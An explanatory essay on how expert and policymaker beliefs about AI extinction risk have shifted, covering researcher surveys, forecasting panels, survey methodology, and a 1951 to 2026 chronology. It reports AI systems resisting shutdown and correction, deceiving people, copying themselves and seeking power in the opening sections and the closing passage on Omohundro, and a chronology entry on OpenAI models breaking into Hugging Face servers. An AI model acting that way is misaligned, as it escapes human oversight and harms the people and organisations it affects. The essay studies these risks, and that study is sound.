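# What changed the minds of experts and policymakers about AI risk

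## What can shift, who counts as an expert, and how a cause is identified

AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument starts from the observations that companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and that nobody has a proven way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A system with the wrong goal and enough skill at planning, deceiving people and copying itself could resist correction until nobody could stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. People could also cause a catastrophe on purpose, for instance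 by using AI to design a lethal pathogen.

Experts dispute all of this. Bengio and colleagues write that some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that talk of a takeover distracts from the economic and computing power that a few companies already hold. In the Associated Press explainer *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it could come.

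A few people have warned of AI risk since the 1950s, and by late 2026 leading researchers, company heads and legislators were doing so in public. Saying that many minds had changed may be too simple, because "belief about AI risk" covers at least six things: the probability a person states for catastrophe, the date by which they expect advanced AI, the priority they give to safety work, how much they think about the subject, what they will say in public, and the policies they adopt or support.

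### Six outcomes

Of the things that can shift, stated probability, nicknamed p(doom), is the best known. Klainerman (2026) lists three such statements in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different periods and conditions, one person could hold all three without contradiction if they thought regulation or a slowdown fairly likely.

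People's estimates of the probability of AI "doom" also refer to different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9% and notes that some people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment.

A timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and it depends on what counts as arrival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) more narrowly, requiring a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than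 five times the cost of human labour. Only the first definition covers physical work such as plumbing, and neither mentions harm.

Priority is a judgement about how much effort a problem should get. Seventy percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but in general they did not think the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people actually want) was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The survey's definition of safety research also included making algorithms easier to interpret and spreading AI's benefits, so someone with no fear of extinction could easily want it to have more priority.

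Salience is how prominent an issue is in someone's mind or on an agenda. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk (extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects). Less than a year earlier, between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents, depending on the question, had given extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, which it is as a measure of attention, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher can put extinction at one in ten and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The coders also counted worries about "alignment and control" separately,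 at 4%.

People can become more willing to speak about AI risk without changing their beliefs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about AI risks. According to OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), current and former OpenAI staff asked in June 2024 for whistleblower protections, which mainly help people who already have something to say. On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation over safety in a post that drew over 110 million views. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) covered the resignation the next day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that influential figures in AI had been giving similar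 odds for years, so public attention jumped even though the experts' odds were mostly old.

Policy is the last of the six, and it has its own causes of change, such as elections and trade rivalry. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025. The essay supports the move but also calls it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat. Someone can take the risk seriously and still want governments to work on something else for now.

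### Why timelines and risk can move apart

Suppose that a catastrophe of this kind requires advanced AI to exist first. Then the probability of catastrophe by some date *T* is a product:

$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P(\text{advanced AI by } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{advanced AI by } T)$$

A person's timeline determines the first factor, and their views about how dangerous the systems are and how well people will handle them mostly determine the second. If someone puts the second factor at 10% and, after a year of startling progress, raises the first from 50% to 90%, the total goes from 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% to 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. This very large change of mind about when AI will arrive only modestly changes their estimate of the chance that it will kill everybody. Someone who leaves the first factor at 50% but doubles the second to 20% ends up higher, at 10%, without changing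 their timeline.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through a longer chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. Only the 65% concerns timing: it is the chance that building the relevant systems becomes possible and affordable by then. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly lists that step as a precondition, apart from the claims about how the systems behave. The other five numbers multiply to about 8%, so even complete certainty about arrival would lift Carlsmith's total only from 5% to 8%. (He called the numbers subjective and unstable.)

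Timelines matter even less when a question has no deadline. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which Grace and colleagues' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median probability of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%. The extinction question set no date, so anyone who already thought HLMI would eventually arrive had no arithmetical reason to revise their answer.

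The two factors interact. Earlier arrival leaves less time to make the systems safe and more years before *T* in which something can go wrong, so a person whose timeline shortens may reasonably raise their estimate of the second factor too. But that is a separate judgement, and in the surveys the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, given HLMI, fell from 14% to 9% over the same period.

### Whose minds

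Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, but survey findings about what AI researchers think depend a good deal on who is invited. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and cautioned that these were experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the complaint that this left out conferences on AI and ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues instead invited researchers who had posted preprints online, including social scientists who study AI.

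Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and separated AI safety specialists from academics and industry staff. The specialists know the arguments for AI risk best, but they are mostly people the arguments had already persuaded, so a high average risk estimate among them is weak evidence that the arguments are good. Other researchers may feel pressure to give low estimates, which are safer for their reputations.

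Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved fairly soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) tracks them alongside "experts" who include economists as well as computer scientists. Its expert median therefore describes a different population from Grace and colleagues' median.

Company leaders see systems that the public has not seen, but they also have money at stake, which could lead them to overstate or understate the risk. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with money at stake. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step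 removed.

In government, legislators vote and make speeches, officials write and enforce rules, and staff largely control which briefings reach them. Because these roles differ, a worried aide to an indifferent senator should not be counted as a worried senator.

### Ranking the evidence for a cause

A randomised experiment is the best way to isolate a cause. A researcher assigns people by chance to read an argument or something unrelated, and any later difference between the groups comes from the argument or from luck. The result is harder to apply outside the experiment, because participants often answer minutes after reading, may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and are rarely policymakers. Such an experiment can therefore show that an argument changes participants' minds without showing that it changed the minds of experts or policymakers.

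A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The averages rose by less than half a point on a ten-level scale. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point. A panel can detect individual changes in both directions, but it shows only when they happened, so anything else that happened in those nine months could be the cause. The people who drop out may also differ from those who stay.

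A shorter gap between surveys leaves fewer possible causes for a change in opinion, but it doesn't isolate one. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard, and the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The median also exaggerates the shift because respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number, and the mean rose by about six points.

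Grace and colleagues used a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample each time. If the answers change, either people changed their minds or different people answered. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six venues, and only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part. The researchers found no notable effect from widening the pool, but in a field with so many newcomers, the average can change without anyone changing their mind. Answers also depend on wording. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

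Process tracing infers causes from the dated order of events, documents and participants' testimony. It is good at ruling out causes, since a letter cannot have caused a bill that was drafted before it. But it can mislead by producing a persuasive story. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, passed the legislature but was vetoed. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it was too timid, and that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation. He concedes that the episode fits both views and so does not show which is right.

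A person's own account of why they changed their mind ranks last as evidence of the cause. It draws on information nobody else has, but people reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and it is more flattering to say they looked at the evidence than to say they changed their minds because their friends did.

Unfortunately, the stronger kinds of evidence are generally harder to get for the most powerful people. Researchers can't randomise what a president reads, for example. For presidents and most company heads, dated documents and their own statements are often the only evidence available.

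### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance makes it especially easy to mistake a change in speech for a change in belief. It occurs when many people privately hold a view but each thinks it rare and keeps quiet, which confirms the others in their mistake. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems that uses the subject as a test case, summarises a well-known Saudi study of 2020. Most of the young married men in the study supported women working outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. About 4% of their wives had jobs. A false consensus can last for years and then collapse suddenly. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that simply revealing the true spread of private opinion changes behaviour quickly.

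Soares thinks something similar held in Washington in 2025. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and they mentioned only the risk of AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity. He also says members of Congress praised his book on the subject in private, but none would endorse it publicly. Soares is an advocate describing people he does not name, and the politicians may have been flattering him. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by another advocate, offers a rival explanation: most of the world's top policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, so they have no hidden worry to reveal.

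If officials were already privately worried, a prominent public warning should change what they say within days but barely change their private estimates of the risk. If they had never considered the matter, a warning or a briefing should change those estimates too. Telling the two explanations apart requires a private measure of officials' views from before the warning, ideally with a question about what they think their peers believe. Grace and colleagues asked researchers a question of this kind, but about timelines, and 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical colleague about when HLMI would exist.

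People also stay silent for other reasons. An employee may know that colleagues agree and still fear losing their job, or the private view may be weaker than it looks. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online discussion, one participant thinks researchers' calm public manner is wildly out of step with the odds they give in surveys, and another doubts that the survey answers support that inference.

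### Chronology, 1951 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing predicts that machines will eventually take control from humans | Veiga |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener warns that people may be unable to stop machines pursuing their own objectives | Veiga |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" | *Humanity in the Age of AI* |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | *Humanity in the Age of AI* |
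| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Grace and colleagues |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development | Grace and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk | Kestin and Soares |
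| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Current and former OpenAI staff publish an open letter on AI risk | OECD |
| February 2025 | Governments meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *Humanity in the Age of AI* |
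| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face | Veiga |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | PBS |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the industry needs to slow down | Veiga |

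## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and officials, 2009 to 2026

AI researchers' timelines shortened sharply between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, but the median probability they gave for an AI catastrophe stayed near 5%, the same as in 2016. The share of researchers who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not had already tripled between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and nearly all of the growth in support for more safety research had also happened by then. ChatGPT can't explain either of these earlier changes, because OpenAI didn't release it until November 2022.

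### Early surveys

The first surveys were small and mostly reached people with a special interest in the subject. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, most of whom expected human-level AI within decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, whose respondents included some of the most cited researchers in AI. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three.

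These dates are a poor starting point for a trend because later surveys set a higher bar for HLMI. Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as HLMI if it could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In later surveys, it had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. So the researchers surveyed in 2016, who put the even-chance date at 2061, weren't necessarily more sceptical than the people polled a few years before.

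### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, have asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. For the second wave, from 12 June to 3 August 2022, they wrote to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The third wave ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the publication of two widely signed open letters about AI risk. The team collected about 21,800 names from six venues, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses. They offered participants $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

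For the main risk question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The survey gave rapidly growing human flourishing as an example of an "extremely good" outcome, and human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" one. The timeline questions came in two versions, one about HLMI and one about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them.

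Most of the figures below come from Grace and colleagues. The shares at 50% or more come from Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
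| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving it at least 50% | 3% | 9% | not given |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Most of the change in the timeline rows came late. The even-chance date for HLMI came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. The second shift is hard to attribute to chance. Among respondents who named a year for a given probability, Grace and colleagues estimated it at about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The mix of question formats doesn't explain the shift either. Even with the format that produced later dates, the 2023 forecast was 34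 years to HLMI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

The dates deserve less trust than the change in them. The 2023 respondents put HLMI and full automation 69 years apart, though the two sound like almost the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved by an average of only one year between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have changed their general sense of how close advanced AI was without reconsidering each task, though a date decades away also has more room to move.

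In the risk rows, by contrast, most of the movement towards worry came before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability given to an extremely good outcome halved, and the share of respondents who put an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%, or roughly 50 of the 559 people who answered. Support for more safety research rose by 19 percentage points in those six years and by 2 points over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT and the letters. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell over that year.

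The wider pool of venues probably doesn't explain the fall, since it made little difference to the answers. Drop-outs could have contributed. Only 73% of the people who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and if less worried people were more likely to give up in 2022, that year's average would have been too high. Some researchers may also have used the new chatbots and found them less frightening than the systems they had imagined. The survey results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

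### How a median can stay still

The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. It doesn't depend on how far the other answers lie from it, so opinion can change a great deal at either end without moving it. Take eleven invented researchers and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| | Answers (%) | Median | Mean | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 5% | 8% | 0 of 11 |
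| Second survey | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50, 70 | 5% | 14.4% | 2 of 11 |

Only the two most worried people changed their minds, from 20% and 30% to 50% and 70%. The mean nearly doubled, and a group that expects catastrophe appeared. The median, which is the sixth answer, is still 5%, so a headline based on it would show no change.

Real respondents choose round numbers, which makes the median even less likely to change. If one of the three researchers at 5% now switches to 10%, the median stays at 5%, but if a second also switches, it rises to 10%.

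In 2022 AI Impacts added two survey questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about AI advances in general, and the other only about people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower question got the higher median, 10% against 5%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called this weird and attributed it to different people having answered each question. The same gap appeared in 2023 with far larger samples. That year, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question and 51% did on the narrower one, so a difference of four percentage points in the share of respondents was enough to double the median.

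Researchers were also more divided than a median of 5% suggests. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while almost half gave it 10% or more. Grace calculated that respondents on average put 31% on the two bad outcomes together, about the same as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had ten years before. The populations differ too much to draw conclusions from the match, but it gives no support to the idea that researchers as a whole were once relaxed about advanced AI and later became alarmed.

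### What researchers who said 5% wanted

Most of the researchers who gave estimates such as a 5% chance of extinction did not conclude that drastic action was needed. Seven months after the first of the two open letters called for a pause, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower", 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose a faster pace.

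In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, down slightly from 59% in 2022. Respondents also judged ten of eleven listed traits at least about as likely as not to appear in leading AI systems by 2043. The exception was taking actions to attain power, which is central to the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction.

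Still, 54% called the alignment problem, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it, very important or among the most important problems in the field. Respondents rated it more important and harder in both 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. As with support for safety research, this looks like a slow change in professional opinion that was well under way before chatbots became widely known.

### The missing 2024 wave

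AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. When a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results would be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote later, still describes them as coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023.

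The best survey series on what AI researchers believe stops in October 2023. It can't show how they reacted to anything in the next three years, which include most of the startling advances in AI and all of the public alarm of 2026.

### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would one day exist, which many researchers doubt.

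This is a fair description of the question with five outcomes, but the questions that named extinction made no such assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive should, if anything, give a lower number when not told to assume it. Yet the mean on the general extinction question was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, against 9% on the question with five outcomes. The format probably explains the difference, because respondents had to divide 100% among the five outcomes but could write any number in a single blank box. Wording clearly affects the answers a lot, but the assumption Dietterich objected to does not seem to have produced the worrying ones.

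Dietterich's refusal is also a small example of a second problem: people who dislike the subject may not take part. In 2024 AI Impacts sent a link that let people say why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two of them wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as pressure to slow AI down. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the effect on the results is small. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it. Even if the 5% who dropped out were all among the least worried, and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%.

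That calculation covers only people who started the survey, and 85% of those contacted never did. Grace has only indirect evidence about those people, and the best of it comes from respondents with little interest in the topic. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, while those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. The overall median of 5% therefore can't be the result of very worried people replying at a higher rate. Some other difference between those who replied and those who didn't might still matter. Grace and colleagues checked public information on a sample of both groups and found that people in industry, women, highly cited authors and researchers in Asia were all less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median,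 of 10%, so the lower response rate among researchers there would have reduced the overall estimate.

A steady bias would distort the level of each survey's results more than the trend between surveys. If worried people were twice as likely to reply in every wave, all the percentages would be too high, but a thirteen-year change in timelines would still indicate that views had changed.

People who write "5%" also may not mean it. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, and that nobody seems to have replicated the effect. The first point is a good defence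 of the median, but it is weaker evidence that people hold these numbers firmly, since a firm belief would not shrink that much after a few examples.

AI researchers are not especially good at predicting AI, as Grace and colleagues concede. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public did worse, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had publicly argued for short timelines, also reports having underestimated progress. This record is a reason not to plan around the 2047 forecast, but the surveys still measure what researchers believe, which is all that a study of changing minds needs from them. Grace similarly argues that the surveys disprove the claim, once common, that nobody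 who works in AI worries about extinction.

### Other groups of researchers

Surveys by other teams put the risk anywhere from well below 5% to about 5%. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from the same two conferences a question much like AI Impacts', and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. If two surveys of the same population can differ by three points, a change of that size between waves may not reflect a change in opinion. The fall in the mean from 14% to 9% is a little larger, but the same caution applies.

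In the spring and early summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed and 64% did not, even though agreeing meant only calling such a catastrophe plausible, not likely. The respondents were about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent.

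Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer, one of the few tests of pluralistic ignorance among AI experts. The guesses were badly wrong on several subjects. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem. Sceptics about scaling were a large majority, and many of them must have thought that majority much smaller than it was. A researcher's impression of what the field thinks is therefore weak evidence of its actual views, even after years of working in it.

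In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI specialists, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. The uncertainty range around the AI specialists' median was about 0.5% to 10%, so it is unclear whether they were more worried than the specialists in nuclear and biological risks.

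### A panel that answers again

The surveys above either took a new sample each time or ran only once. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question for the first time, the one about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents answer it on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

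Forecasting Research Institute staff compared the answers with those from the summer of 2025. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. The public's average hardly changed. The typical expert had already placed AI near the level of electricity and became surer of it. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters started lower and rose more, which fits Todd's finding that they had underestimated AI the most.

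An expert who raises their estimate of AI's impact from that of credit cards to that of electricity may see the larger impact as a benefit rather than a greater risk. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, but only 42% of the public did.

The experts' timelines were not especially short. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, and if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's AGI covers only non-physical work, so it should arrive before HLMI, but the experts' date is three years later than AI researchers' 2023 estimate for HLMI. The two groups are made up differently, so this doesn't show that anyone lengthened their timeline, and joining different surveys into one line on a graph can mislead.

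Some of the panel's near-term forecasts were already close to being met. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models could succeed at that rate on tasks that take a person 3.1 hours.

The ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and turned to catastrophe. The institute defined one as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and asked for its probability in two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused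 by AI was:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers link timelines to risk in a way that the AI Impacts surveys do not. Suppose someone accepts both figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only slow and rapid progress. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their estimate of the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a year of surprises raises that 20% to 50%, their estimate rises to 6%, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous either scenario is. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

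The experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Some participants expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything worse could happen. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

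The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the catastrophe question only once, so the answers can't show a trend. The tenth wave was about AI's benefits, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. No published wave seems to have measured the panel's view of catastrophic risk since September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic put the subject on front pages.

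Critics also objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute worded one of the panel's results. To learn how fast participants expected AI to advance by 2030, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. But someone might be certain that AI will progress moderately and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report and announcement in response, according to comments beneath its *Introducing LEAP*. The correction doesn't affect the repeated question about impact or the estimates of catastrophe.

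### People who work on AI safety

People whose job is to prevent an AI catastrophe give estimates several times higher. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 5% on a similar question with no deadline. The median in the AI Impacts series never moved by nearly as much as the gap between these two groups. Quoting the 5% in 2023 and the 25% in 2026 would suggest that expert fears had increased fivefold, even if none of the experts had changed their minds. The 25% reflects who enters the field more than what changed between those years. Measuring change within that group would require earlier answers from the same people.

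### Officials

Evidence about people in government is very limited. The best survey is by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, who questioned local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republican support changed more, rising to a majority between the two waves. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

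The changes among local officials and researchers are not directly comparable, although the two surveys cover almost the same period. Researchers' timelines changed, while local Republicans changed their view about policy, which they could have done because of worries about privacy or jobs without considering extinction. Local officials also don't write national AI laws or negotiate with the companies that build frontier models.

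Nobody appears to have published a survey of national legislators' estimates of AI risk, let alone one that was repeated with the same legislators, so there is no baseline measure of their private views from before ChatGPT. Whether they had been worried all along can only be inferred from their public statements and actions and from the testimony of people who met them.

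## Arguments, books and structured debates

Arguments alone seem to have done little to change the minds of informed people who had already formed a view. People who had barely encountered the arguments changed their minds more, at least briefly. In the most thorough test so far, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the case for AI risk, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

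### Before modern AI

By 1965 Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had each made part of the case for worrying about AI. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and so on. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. These arguments had little visible effect on AI research, which spent the next few decades struggling to get programs to do far simpler things.

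In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a powerful AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to instil them, and that this would be very hard. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro added in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this instrumental convergence.

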